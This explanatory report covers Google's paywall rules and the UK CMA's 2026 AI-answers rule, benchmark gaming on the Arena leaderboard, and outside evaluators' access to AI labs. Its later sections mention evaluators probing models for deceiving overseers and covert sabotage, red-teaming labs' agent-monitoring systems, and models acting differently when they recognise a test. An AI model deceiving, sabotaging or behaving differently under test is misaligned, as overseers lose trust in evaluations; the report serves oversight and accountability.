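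The publisher first puts a named marker, such as "paywall", around each paid part of the page. It then adds a short block of code that describes the article. This code sets the `isAccessibleForFree` property to "false" and names the marker, so that Google's software can identify the paragraphs ordinary visitors can't see. Finally, the publisher lets Googlebot fetch the whole page.

Sullivan, who had spent years catching publishers out, was by 2024 explaining these rules as Google's search liaison. Ryan Singel, a technology journalist, had called the system "leaky" because he believed it required publishers to put the paid text in the page's code, where anybody could find it. In a comment reprinted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2024), Sullivan replied that a publisher should show the full content to Google's crawler "and only us", and that the label then signals to Google that the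 publisher isn't trying to deceive it. The server could withhold the text from everyone else, he said, and check Google's published IP addresses to catch impostors. He added that leaks tended to come from Google's stored copies of pages, which publishers could block.

Cheating became harder to detect when Google stopped requiring publishers to show search visitors the same article as Googlebot and instead let them declare that the article was paywalled. Under First Click Free, a disguised visit by Google or a click by any reader could reveal that a publisher was withholding an article before the free allowance ran out. Under the new system, non-subscribers aren't expected to see the full text, so somebody has to log in as a subscriber to confirm that paying readers get what Googlebot got. Google offers publishers a tool that finds errors in their structured data, but it can't tell whether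 the declaration is true.

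## The UK's 2026 rule on Google's use of publishers' pages in AI answers

After First Click Free ended, a publisher could show Googlebot a paywalled article and keep its place in search without letting anyone read the article for free. But Google now also uses the pages Googlebot collects to write AI answers, and until 2026 a publisher that refused this use risked losing visibility in search. On 3 June 2026 the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered Google to let publishers refuse that use and still appear in search results.

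### One crawler, two uses

Google's search engine has two main AI features. AI Overviews are short summaries above the ordinary links. AI Mode is a conversational search page that splits a question into several searches and writes a single answer. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reports that AI Overviews has over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode has over one billion.

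Both features rely on grounding, which is finding web pages relevant to a question and using them to support the answer. For example, if a newspaper reports that a rail strike will start on Tuesday and somebody asks Google when it starts, an AI Overview can give the day and link to the newspaper. The reader then has little reason to click. According to Fortune (2026), the CMA had already found that news publishers lost traffic after AI Overviews arrived because fewer people clicked through to the articles.

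Google did offer publishers a control called Google-Extended, set in the robots.txt file. It kept their pages out of the training of Google's Gemini models, and out of grounding for products outside search, such as the Gemini assistant. Google could still use the pages to ground AI Overviews and AI Mode, and to fine-tune the models behind them, so the newspaper's strike story could still be summarised at the top of the results.

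The other ways of refusing did publishers more harm in ordinary search. According to Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, its limits on snippets, the lines of text under a link, also apply to AI Overviews. But a publisher that used these limits lost its snippets in ordinary results too. Blocking Googlebot altogether did even more harm, because it stopped Google from crawling the publisher's pages for search.

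### What the CMA objected to

On 10 October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which means substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA impose proportionate rules on a company with this status without proving that the company has broken the law. The CMA put a draft of the rule out for consultation on 28 January 2026, and the final version was the first such rule it imposed on Google.

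The Act limits what these rules can do. The most important power here is in section 20(3)(d). The CMA uses it in its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* to stop Google "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI services alongside its search engine.

The CMA therefore objected to tying, which means making one thing available only to those who also accept another. Publishers can't easily do without Google's search traffic. Google used the access they gave it for search to supply its own AI products, which compete with other companies' AI products and can replace a visit to the publisher's page. The CMA's case depends on both Google's dominance and its second use of the pages. A publisher could refuse a small search engine that did the same thing and lose very little. If Google had used the pages only for ordinary search results, publishers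 would have had no second use to refuse.

The CMA did not change the basic exchange of pages for visibility in search. First Click Free also made visibility conditional, but the free articles went to searchers and did not feed a separate Google product. A safety auditor with no AI products of its own would not obviously raise the CMA's concern either.

Google complained that the rule could put it under "heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". The rule does restrict Google more heavily, but those rivals don't have comparable power over publishers. For example, a newspaper can block OpenAI's crawlers and keep its place in Google's results.

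### What Google must do

Publishers can now withhold their pages from training, fine-tuning and grounding, both in search and in Google's other AI products. For grounding in search, Google must let them choose by directory (a section of a site) and by single page, so a newspaper could offer its match reports and withhold its investigations. Google does not have to remove anything a model learned before the publisher opted out.

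Google may not penalise publishers for opting out, for example by ranking them lower in ordinary results. The CMA added this ban partly because publishers might fear that Google would retaliate in other countries. Google also may not get around a refusal by means such as paying another company to crawl the site.

When Google uses a page in an AI answer in search, it must credit the source clearly and accurately and give readers a clear way to reach it. It must also tell publishers how often their pages appear in AI features and how often people click, separately from the figures for ordinary search. The CMA expects Google to mark visits that come from AI features so that publishers can check whether those visitors stay or subscribe. The CMA thought publishers would trust their own measurements more than Google's.

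The rule protects publishers anywhere in the world, but only for AI output shown to people in the UK. It runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

### What publishers asked for

*Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) sets out the CMA's reasons for the rule and records what publishers and others requested during the consultation. The table lists the main requests.

| Request | CMA's response | Reason |
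|---|---|---|
| Control over fine-tuning | Agreed | Google could otherwise fine-tune on pages withheld from grounding |
| Choice for single pages | Agreed, and put it in the binding text | Many sites can afford to withdraw only some of their pages |
| Separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode | Declined | Extra complexity, with no evidence of need |
| Ban on using withheld pages found in open-source datasets | Declined | Anyone can use these datasets |
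| Rules on payment | Postponed | The CMA wants to see whether the opt-out helps publishers to bargain |
| Independent audit at the start | Declined | Google must report regularly, and the CMA can investigate |
| Separate crawlers for search and AI | Declined | Higher cost for a similar effect |

Under the exception for open-source datasets, Google can still obtain a copy that somebody else collected of an article the publisher has withheld. This probably matters more for training than for grounding, since an old copy of a news site is little help in answering questions about today's news.

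Google resisted several of these requests. It argued that a choice for single pages would force it to recrawl sites repeatedly and would confuse users. The CMA saw no evidence of extra crawling and noted that Google already offered page-level settings for other purposes. Google later said it could provide the choice if given nine months. It also opposed separate choices for training and grounding outside search. It said publishers could then "free-ride" by accepting grounding for the traffic while refusing the training that makes the products possible. The CMA did not require separate choices.

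### Why the CMA did not order separate crawlers

Many publishers wanted Google to use one crawler for search and another for AI. They could then have blocked the AI crawler themselves, and their server records would have shown what each crawler fetched. One trade association pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI already ran separate crawlers. Google called the idea an extreme remedy that would disrupt search, and Microsoft also thought it disproportionate.

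The CMA judged that separate crawlers and better controls would work about equally well, and chose the controls because they would cost less. Googlebot did about half of all web crawling in May 2025, while Google's other crawlers together did less than 8%, so a second crawler covering the whole web would have been a much bigger undertaking than those. It would also have put a small burden on each site, and the CMA said these burdens would add up across Google's index.

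The CMA had a better reason than cost for not requiring separate crawlers. Even with two crawlers, Google could pass the pages it had collected for search to its AI systems internally, so somebody would have to check what happened inside Google under either arrangement. That is correct, although separate crawlers would have given publishers some evidence that did not come from Google.

The case for an independent audit was strong because compliance depends on what happens inside Google. Several publishers and the internet company Cloudflare asked for one at the outset. Google said it would be inefficient and disproportionate, and that its own internal processes should be enough. The CMA decided to rely first on Google's implementation plan and on compliance reports that Google must submit every six months for the first year. If the CMA has concerns, it can demand information or commission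 a report from an outside expert.

Publishers can catch some breaches without an audit. If an AI Overview cites a page that its owner has withheld, anyone who runs the search can see it. Search results don't show whether Google used a page for training, so publishers depend on Google's account of its training and on the CMA's willingness to test that account.

### How far Google has got

Google announced its opt-out on the same day as the CMA's order. The opt-out is a switch in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, that controls whether AI features in search can show a site and use it to ground their answers. Google says it does not use the setting to rank ordinary results. Sites are included unless their owners opt out, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*.

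The switch does not cover training. Google told the CMA that it could exclude pages from the fine-tuning of its search AI models if publishers withheld them through Google-Extended. A publisher that wants to refuse every AI use therefore probably needs both the switch and Google-Extended.

Google tested the switch with some UK sites before releasing it worldwide on 31 August (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*). The CMA could not have required the worldwide release. Site owners can also register part of a site separately in Search Console, and its setting can override the one for the whole site. Google probably intends to provide the choice for directories this way.

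The reports that Google launched in June showed only how often pages appeared in AI features, not how often people clicked on them. On 2 November, Google still had nothing to announce about adding more data, according to *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026). Google added click data on 1 December, two days before most of the CMA's rule took legal force. The choice for single pages is not due until 3 March 2027.

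### The price of opting out

A publisher that opts out keeps its ordinary ranking but loses any visits that the AI features would have sent. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reported that one site tested this by opting out and estimated that AI features had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google. To break even, such a site would need about 27% more clicks (21 ÷ 79) from its ordinary listings, which supply the other 79%. Clicks on ordinary listings may have risen in the test, but one site's result is weak evidence about the rest of the web.

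News publishers may have more to lose by opting out. Google sometimes places its row of top news stories inside an AI Overview, and one analyst expects publishers that opt out to disappear from that row, according to Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google's AI search features means now*. Google has not confirmed this. If the analyst is right, the CMA's ban on retaliation might not protect these publishers, because it covers only results outside the AI features.

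The new click data gives publishers a better basis for deciding. Google says that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features get a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Most of the sites checked in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) did not, though they were not a representative sample. The data also can't show how many people read an AI answer and never visited a site they would otherwise have opened.

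Some respondents had warned the CMA that AI Overviews were too prominent for publishers to opt out of, and wanted it to move faster on payment. The CMA says it will bring forward further measures if publishers do not get a fair exchange of value.

### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission has been investigating the same practices since December 2025. Unlike the CMA, it is examining whether Google broke competition law, and it can impose fines of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

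In July 2026 the European Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out, with replies due by 28 August. It asked whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence that decision. The answers could determine the outcome of the investigation, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). The Commission also asked about Google's plan to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode in a single AI search. That plan could make the opt-out less valuable, because keeping an ordinary ranking helps publishers less if fewer people look at ordinary results.

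Five French organisations representing publishers and digital marketing businesses announced a complaint to the Commission on 29 October, while the investigation was still open. They said publishers had no "effective control" over the use of their content, even though Google's opt-out had been available worldwide for two months. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that the organisations published no traffic figures, so outsiders can't tell how much traffic French sites have lost since the AI features launched there on 22 July.

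## Public leaderboards that rank models in return for access

Google can set terms for publishers because so many of their readers arrive through its search engine. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is a public leaderboard, a website that ranks models by performance. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023. A developer gives Arena access to a model and gains a high public rank if the model does well. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that consumers and investors treat these ranks as credible evidence of quality. Arena both evaluates the models and controls their ranking, as Google did with publishers' pages under First Click Free.

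### How votes become a score

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B" so that their reputations can't sway the visitor's vote. The site reveals the names only after the visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes.

Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry method, also common in sports rankings, because simply counting wins would favor models that met weak opponents. The method gives each model a strength. If two models have strengths *a* and *b*, the first should beat the second with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*).

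If model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats model C in 60 of 100, then A is 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is 1.5 times as strong as C. If C's strength is 1, B's is 1.5 and A's is 2.25, so A should beat C in 2.25 / 3.25, or 69%, of votes, even though no vote has compared the two directly. Arena reports scores on a scale like the one used in chess, where 400 points mean a tenfold difference in strength. A ratio of 1.5 is about 70 points, so if C scores 1,000, B scores 1,070 and A scores 1,141. With hundreds of models and conflicting votes, the software chooses the strengths that make the whole record of votes most likely.

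Rating gaps near the top are small. Hays and colleagues report that in March 2026 the first-ranked model beat the twentieth in only 58% of votes, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points.

### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, but people who tried the downloadable model elsewhere found it noticeably different.

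LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. That version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Formatting seems to account for only part of the difference. LMArena's "style control" setting adjusts for length and formatting, and with it on, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. Either the setting failed to adjust for much of what Meta had tuned, or the experimental version really was better at conversation.

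Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. He blamed the uneven quality on outside services that were still setting the model up. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), LMArena answered that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena also promised to update its rules, which had not expressly forbidden customised versions.

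Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. By his own account, he had almost no involvement with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports both remarks.

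The episode closely resembles cloaking. Like Googlebot, LMArena's voters judged one version, and the ranking then served as advertising for another. A cloaking site hides the switch, but Meta put the word "experimental" in both the announcement and the model's name. However, it did not say that the downloadable model might score much lower.

People noticed the mismatch because they could download the released model and try it, much as any reader could click a Google result and hit a paywall. The penalty was mild compared with Google's for cloaking. LMArena ranked the released version and let people draw their own conclusions.

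### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. The researchers combined records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To trace unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site itself and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves.

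Google had 10 private variants in the same period, the startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had 43 in total, counting those on LMArena's separate leaderboard for image understanding. A company could see each variant's score privately and release only the one that scored highest.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* has 13 authors, eight of whom worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on LMArena's leaderboard. The team began the study after noticing that LMArena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals' models. But LMArena did not dispute the paper's count of 27 variants in its reply. The abstract on the website of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, still gives that number, though it attributes the variants only to "one provider".

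Developers also get data from LMArena, because a company can keep the visitors' prompts that go to its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) had received 29.7% combined. One reason is that LMArena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of contests, against 3.3% for Reka's. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Companies also get extra prompts by testing private variants of their models.

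To test whether the data helps, the researchers trained a small Cohere model on three mixtures of examples. The version trained without LMArena examples beat a Meta model 23.5% of the time on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. The version trained with 70% LMArena examples won 49.9% of the time. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 65.9%, down from 66.5% without the LMArena examples, so the training had improved the model on LMArena's kind of prompt but not in general.

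LMArena shares prompts with the companies whose models it tests, which would be a bad practice for an auditor to copy. About 7.3% of its prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, so a company that had kept the December prompts already had some of the ones used in January.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of one model, and each gets 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Each copy should win half the time, but chance typically moves its share of wins by √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, which changes its score by about 11 points. Each copy has a 16% chance of scoring at least 11 points too high, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%.

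If the company publishes only its best result, the public will therefore usually see an overestimate. With 27 copies, the top score is on average about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. With 3,000 votes for each copy, the excess falls to about 13 points. This is the winner's curse, which *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) traces to research on auctions for oil leases, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the amount of oil.

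Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real LMArena site without saying they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Hays and colleagues later proved that submitting copies can help a company under Arena's scoring method even if voters behave exactly as the method assumes, because each copy is another chance at a high score. They propose asking each company to rank its own models first. If the votes contradict the company's order, the models involved all get the lowest of their scores. Had Cohere ranked the copy that scored 1,052 above the one that scored 1,069, both would have received 1,052. An extra copy could then lower the score of the company's top-ranked model but not raise it. But the proposal assumes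 that companies release every model they submit, so it would not deal with private variants.

### LMArena's reply

The sharpest disagreement was over how much companies gain from private testing. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena ran its own simulation and found a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The method used above for identical copies gives 14 points in that case, so LMArena is roughly right about the effect of chance.

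Real variants also differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is a fair defence if the company then releases the winning model, but in Maverick's case it released a different one.

LMArena also argued that the error disappears as new visitors vote, but it shrinks slowly. If a score is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, and the site pools old votes with new ones, another 2,000 votes reduce the excess to about 8 points. Reducing it to 1.3 points would take 27,000 new votes in total.

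The table covers the other main points in dispute.

| Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data | Open models make up 40.9% | Mostly a matter of definition: adding open-weight models to the study's figure gives 38.6% |
| Identical copies got different scores | The margins of error overlapped | True, but a company that saw both scores could still publish only the luckier one |
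| A few companies got preferential testing | Any company could submit variants if there was capacity, and Cohere had tested nine | The rule may have been equal, but its use was not |
| The policy on private testing was unstated | The site had published it in March 2024 | The policy was public, but the number of variants each company tested was not |
| Training on the site's data improved results by 112% | The test used Arena-Hard and an AI judge, not the site's voters | LMArena is right that nobody measured the gain on the live leaderboard |

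### Arena's rules in 2026

Since September 2025 the site has marked a score as "preliminary" if a company tested the model anonymously before release, until enough new votes arrive. It also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked. But it did not adopt their two main proposals, to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Companies may still test several variants privately and withdraw any of them.

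Arena now has a same-version rule, described in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, for models that it ranks shortly before their official release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version. Models already on the market must be available to the public as downloadable weights, through a programming interface or in a service such as ChatGPT.

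The policy does not explain how Arena would discover a difference. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can tell which requests come from Arena's account and could send them to a better model. Google caught cloaking by fetching pages a second time without identifying itself as Google. Arena could similarly buy access through an ordinary account and compare the answers. It would need many of them, because a model's answers vary from one request to the next.

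It can also be hard to say what counts as the same version. Two services running identical weights can behave quite differently if they use different system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. In April, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let a developer choose the system prompt, but by October Arena had removed the sentence allowing this. The company that hosts a model can matter as well. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site lists copies of one image generator separately because they run on different companies' servers.

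Arena began as an academic project and is now a company backed by venture capital. It raised $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz and others in May 2025 and announced another $150 million in January 2026, according to *Arena (AI platform)*. Its changelog refers to "our customers". If these include the developers it ranks, Arena has a financial reason to treat them leniently, in addition to needing their best models to attract visitors.

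Other testers depend less on developers' cooperation. Artificial Analysis, which runs models through standard sets of questions, and the research group Epoch AI both scored the released Maverick. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the group was then tracking. Testers that wait for the public release know they have the right version, but their results come too late to influence the decision to release. They can still make mistakes. Artificial Analysis raised the score of Scout, a smaller Llama 4 model, from 36 to 43 after it began accepting answers phrased as "The best answer is A".

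### What voters can and cannot see

Arena's voters have black-box access. They see how a model answers prompts that people care about, which a fixed test may not include. In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which uses records of AI agents at work to rank them on failures such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely reporting that a task is finished. A safety auditor would want much the same information.

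Arena votes provide no direct evidence about a model's training data, its activations or its developer's decisions. A high score doesn't show whether the developer trained the model on prompts it had collected from Arena, or how many variants it discarded.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a model's lead lost its statistical support. It examines 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed questions. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to distinguish from chance even if the developer had tried only one model. One of the other three would lose its support if the developer had secretly tried as few as three variants. The result also depends on how alike the variants are, since similar models tend to get the same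 questions wrong. By this method, 27 related variants can count as 5 to 19 independent attempts. An auditor with access to the developer's test records could count the variants and compare their scores directly.

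## Outside testing by agreement with AI companies, and the White House accord

AI companies have agreed to show a few outside evaluators unreleased models and internal records. These evaluators can ask a developer how many versions of a model it tried first, which visitors who vote on Arena can't do, although they can read the model's answers. The companies made these agreements voluntarily, so they decide how much to show and can usually stop when they like.

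### What evaluators receive

Many agreements cover tests before a model's release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside teams early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during its development. For GPT-5, the teams tested how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyberattacks. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints. Such comparisons can show when a fault such as deception appeared, so the developer knows which stage of training to examine.

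Evaluators sometimes also get a model's raw reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. Users often see only a summary of that text. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, used raw reasoning, internal models and other non-public information supplied by four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic has shown METR internal documents as well. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on sabotage, meaning harm a model might do by secretly working against people. When METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared five passages it had cut from the public version and a draft of its own internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions.

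Some evaluators test a company's defences instead of its models. METR's *Updates* describes a staff member who spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and, in October 2026, a similar exercise at OpenAI by one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which nobody could have discovered by chatting with the public model.

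In autumn 2026 the companies began letting evaluators work inside them for months at a time. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Depending on the task, these groups may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the responsible engineers.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. They will look for signs that training rewarded such behaviour, try to provoke it in tests, and search records of the models' use inside OpenAI for real attempts. They will also check whether a model's reasoning would reveal this behaviour.

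### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what this kind of access can produce. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. If each model helps build the next, progress could outrun the company's ability to test its models.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time (about 28 person-weeks), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark results, staff numbers, the computing power used for training and records of how employees used AI. The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems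 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR therefore relied mainly on access to data, documents and people, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

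Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said the gap could exist because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, AI has added 0.8 of the old pace and everything else 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

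The evidence for some acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a doubling, because every version of the analysis shows an acceleration but the lowest estimate is very small. Most of the data also comes from tasks with clear right answers. An AI that has become twice as good at those tasks may not have improved as much at choosing which experiment to run.

### Who had the last word

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

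METR therefore had the final say over its conclusions, but Anthropic decided which evidence METR could disclose. METR partly made up for this with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Other experts who might interpret that evidence differently can't examine it.

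Liam Byrne, the chair of a committee of British MPs, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the missing information (White, 2026). White concedes that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. White does not discuss letting the MPs read the material in private, a form of tiered disclosure.

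Other agreements divide control differently. For METR's report of early 2026, the four companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a cut only if it thought the cut was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Each company could also have withdrawn partway through for any reason. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

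OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It has more control over whether Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say. For example, Apollo can publish an engineer's claim that the company skipped a safety test only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from a log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to answer, because a refusal also looks bad.

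Redactions do not always matter much. Sato, who works at METR, listed what the organization had cut from its 2025 report on GPT-5: some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, and background on an interim report. Sato said none of this had affected the conclusions.

### The August risk report

While METR was at Anthropic, it also read the private version of a risk report the company had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

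METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording is partly defensible, because 1.97 is less than two and the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader of the public version would not have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

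The wording affected how people judged the danger. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In one respect this resembles a publisher showing a crawler one page and a reader another. Google could catch that without the publisher's help, but METR could compare the two versions of the risk report only because Anthropic gave it both. METR could then tell the public that they differed. An evaluator who had seen only the public version would have had no reason to object to the wording.

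METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic report more severely. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. That report relied on a survey of how employees used the company's models, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and how coarse the questions were. METR also had evidence that people judge AI's effect on their work poorly, because experienced programmers in its 2025 experiment believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

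Most of the evidence behind the February report was not public either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal test suites, the staff survey and monitoring for signs of acceleration as examples of the unpublished evidence. METR had seen some of this through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out.

### Why companies hold back, and what evaluators object to

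Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information private. Some of it could help malicious people, and some of it, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show evaluators the information and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. In November, METR could publish little of the evidence.

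Evaluators can also leak information. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. These precautions reduce the risk, but each evaluator with access is another organisation that could leak.

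Security is a good reason to restrict who can copy a model's weights, but a weaker reason to withhold a chart of benchmark scores from the public. Anthropic justified withholding the chart on commercial grounds. Outsiders can't easily assess that justification, because only someone who has seen the chart can say how much it would help a competitor.

Evaluators have complained about short testing times as well as secrecy. In 2025 METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. A rushed test can make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

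In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies give evaluators little to verify because they rarely make standard, structured claims about risk that could be shown to be true or false. A financial auditor can check a company's stated profit against accounting rules, but nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If Cotra is right, an auditor with full access would still have to make a judgement, and the public would need to see the evidence to know whether it was a good one.

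Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR runs on donations, took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment and used free tokens from the company mostly to analyse data. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could offend a company without endangering its finances. But it still needs companies to give it access, which money can't replace.

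Goodfire's position at OpenAI is less clear. It will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but outsiders checking OpenAI's claims should give more weight to Apollo Research and METR, which plan to publish assessments.

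### When a model recognises a test

Apollo Research's experiment with o3 suggested that a model may act differently when it recognises a test. How much this matters depends partly on how often models can tell they are being tested.

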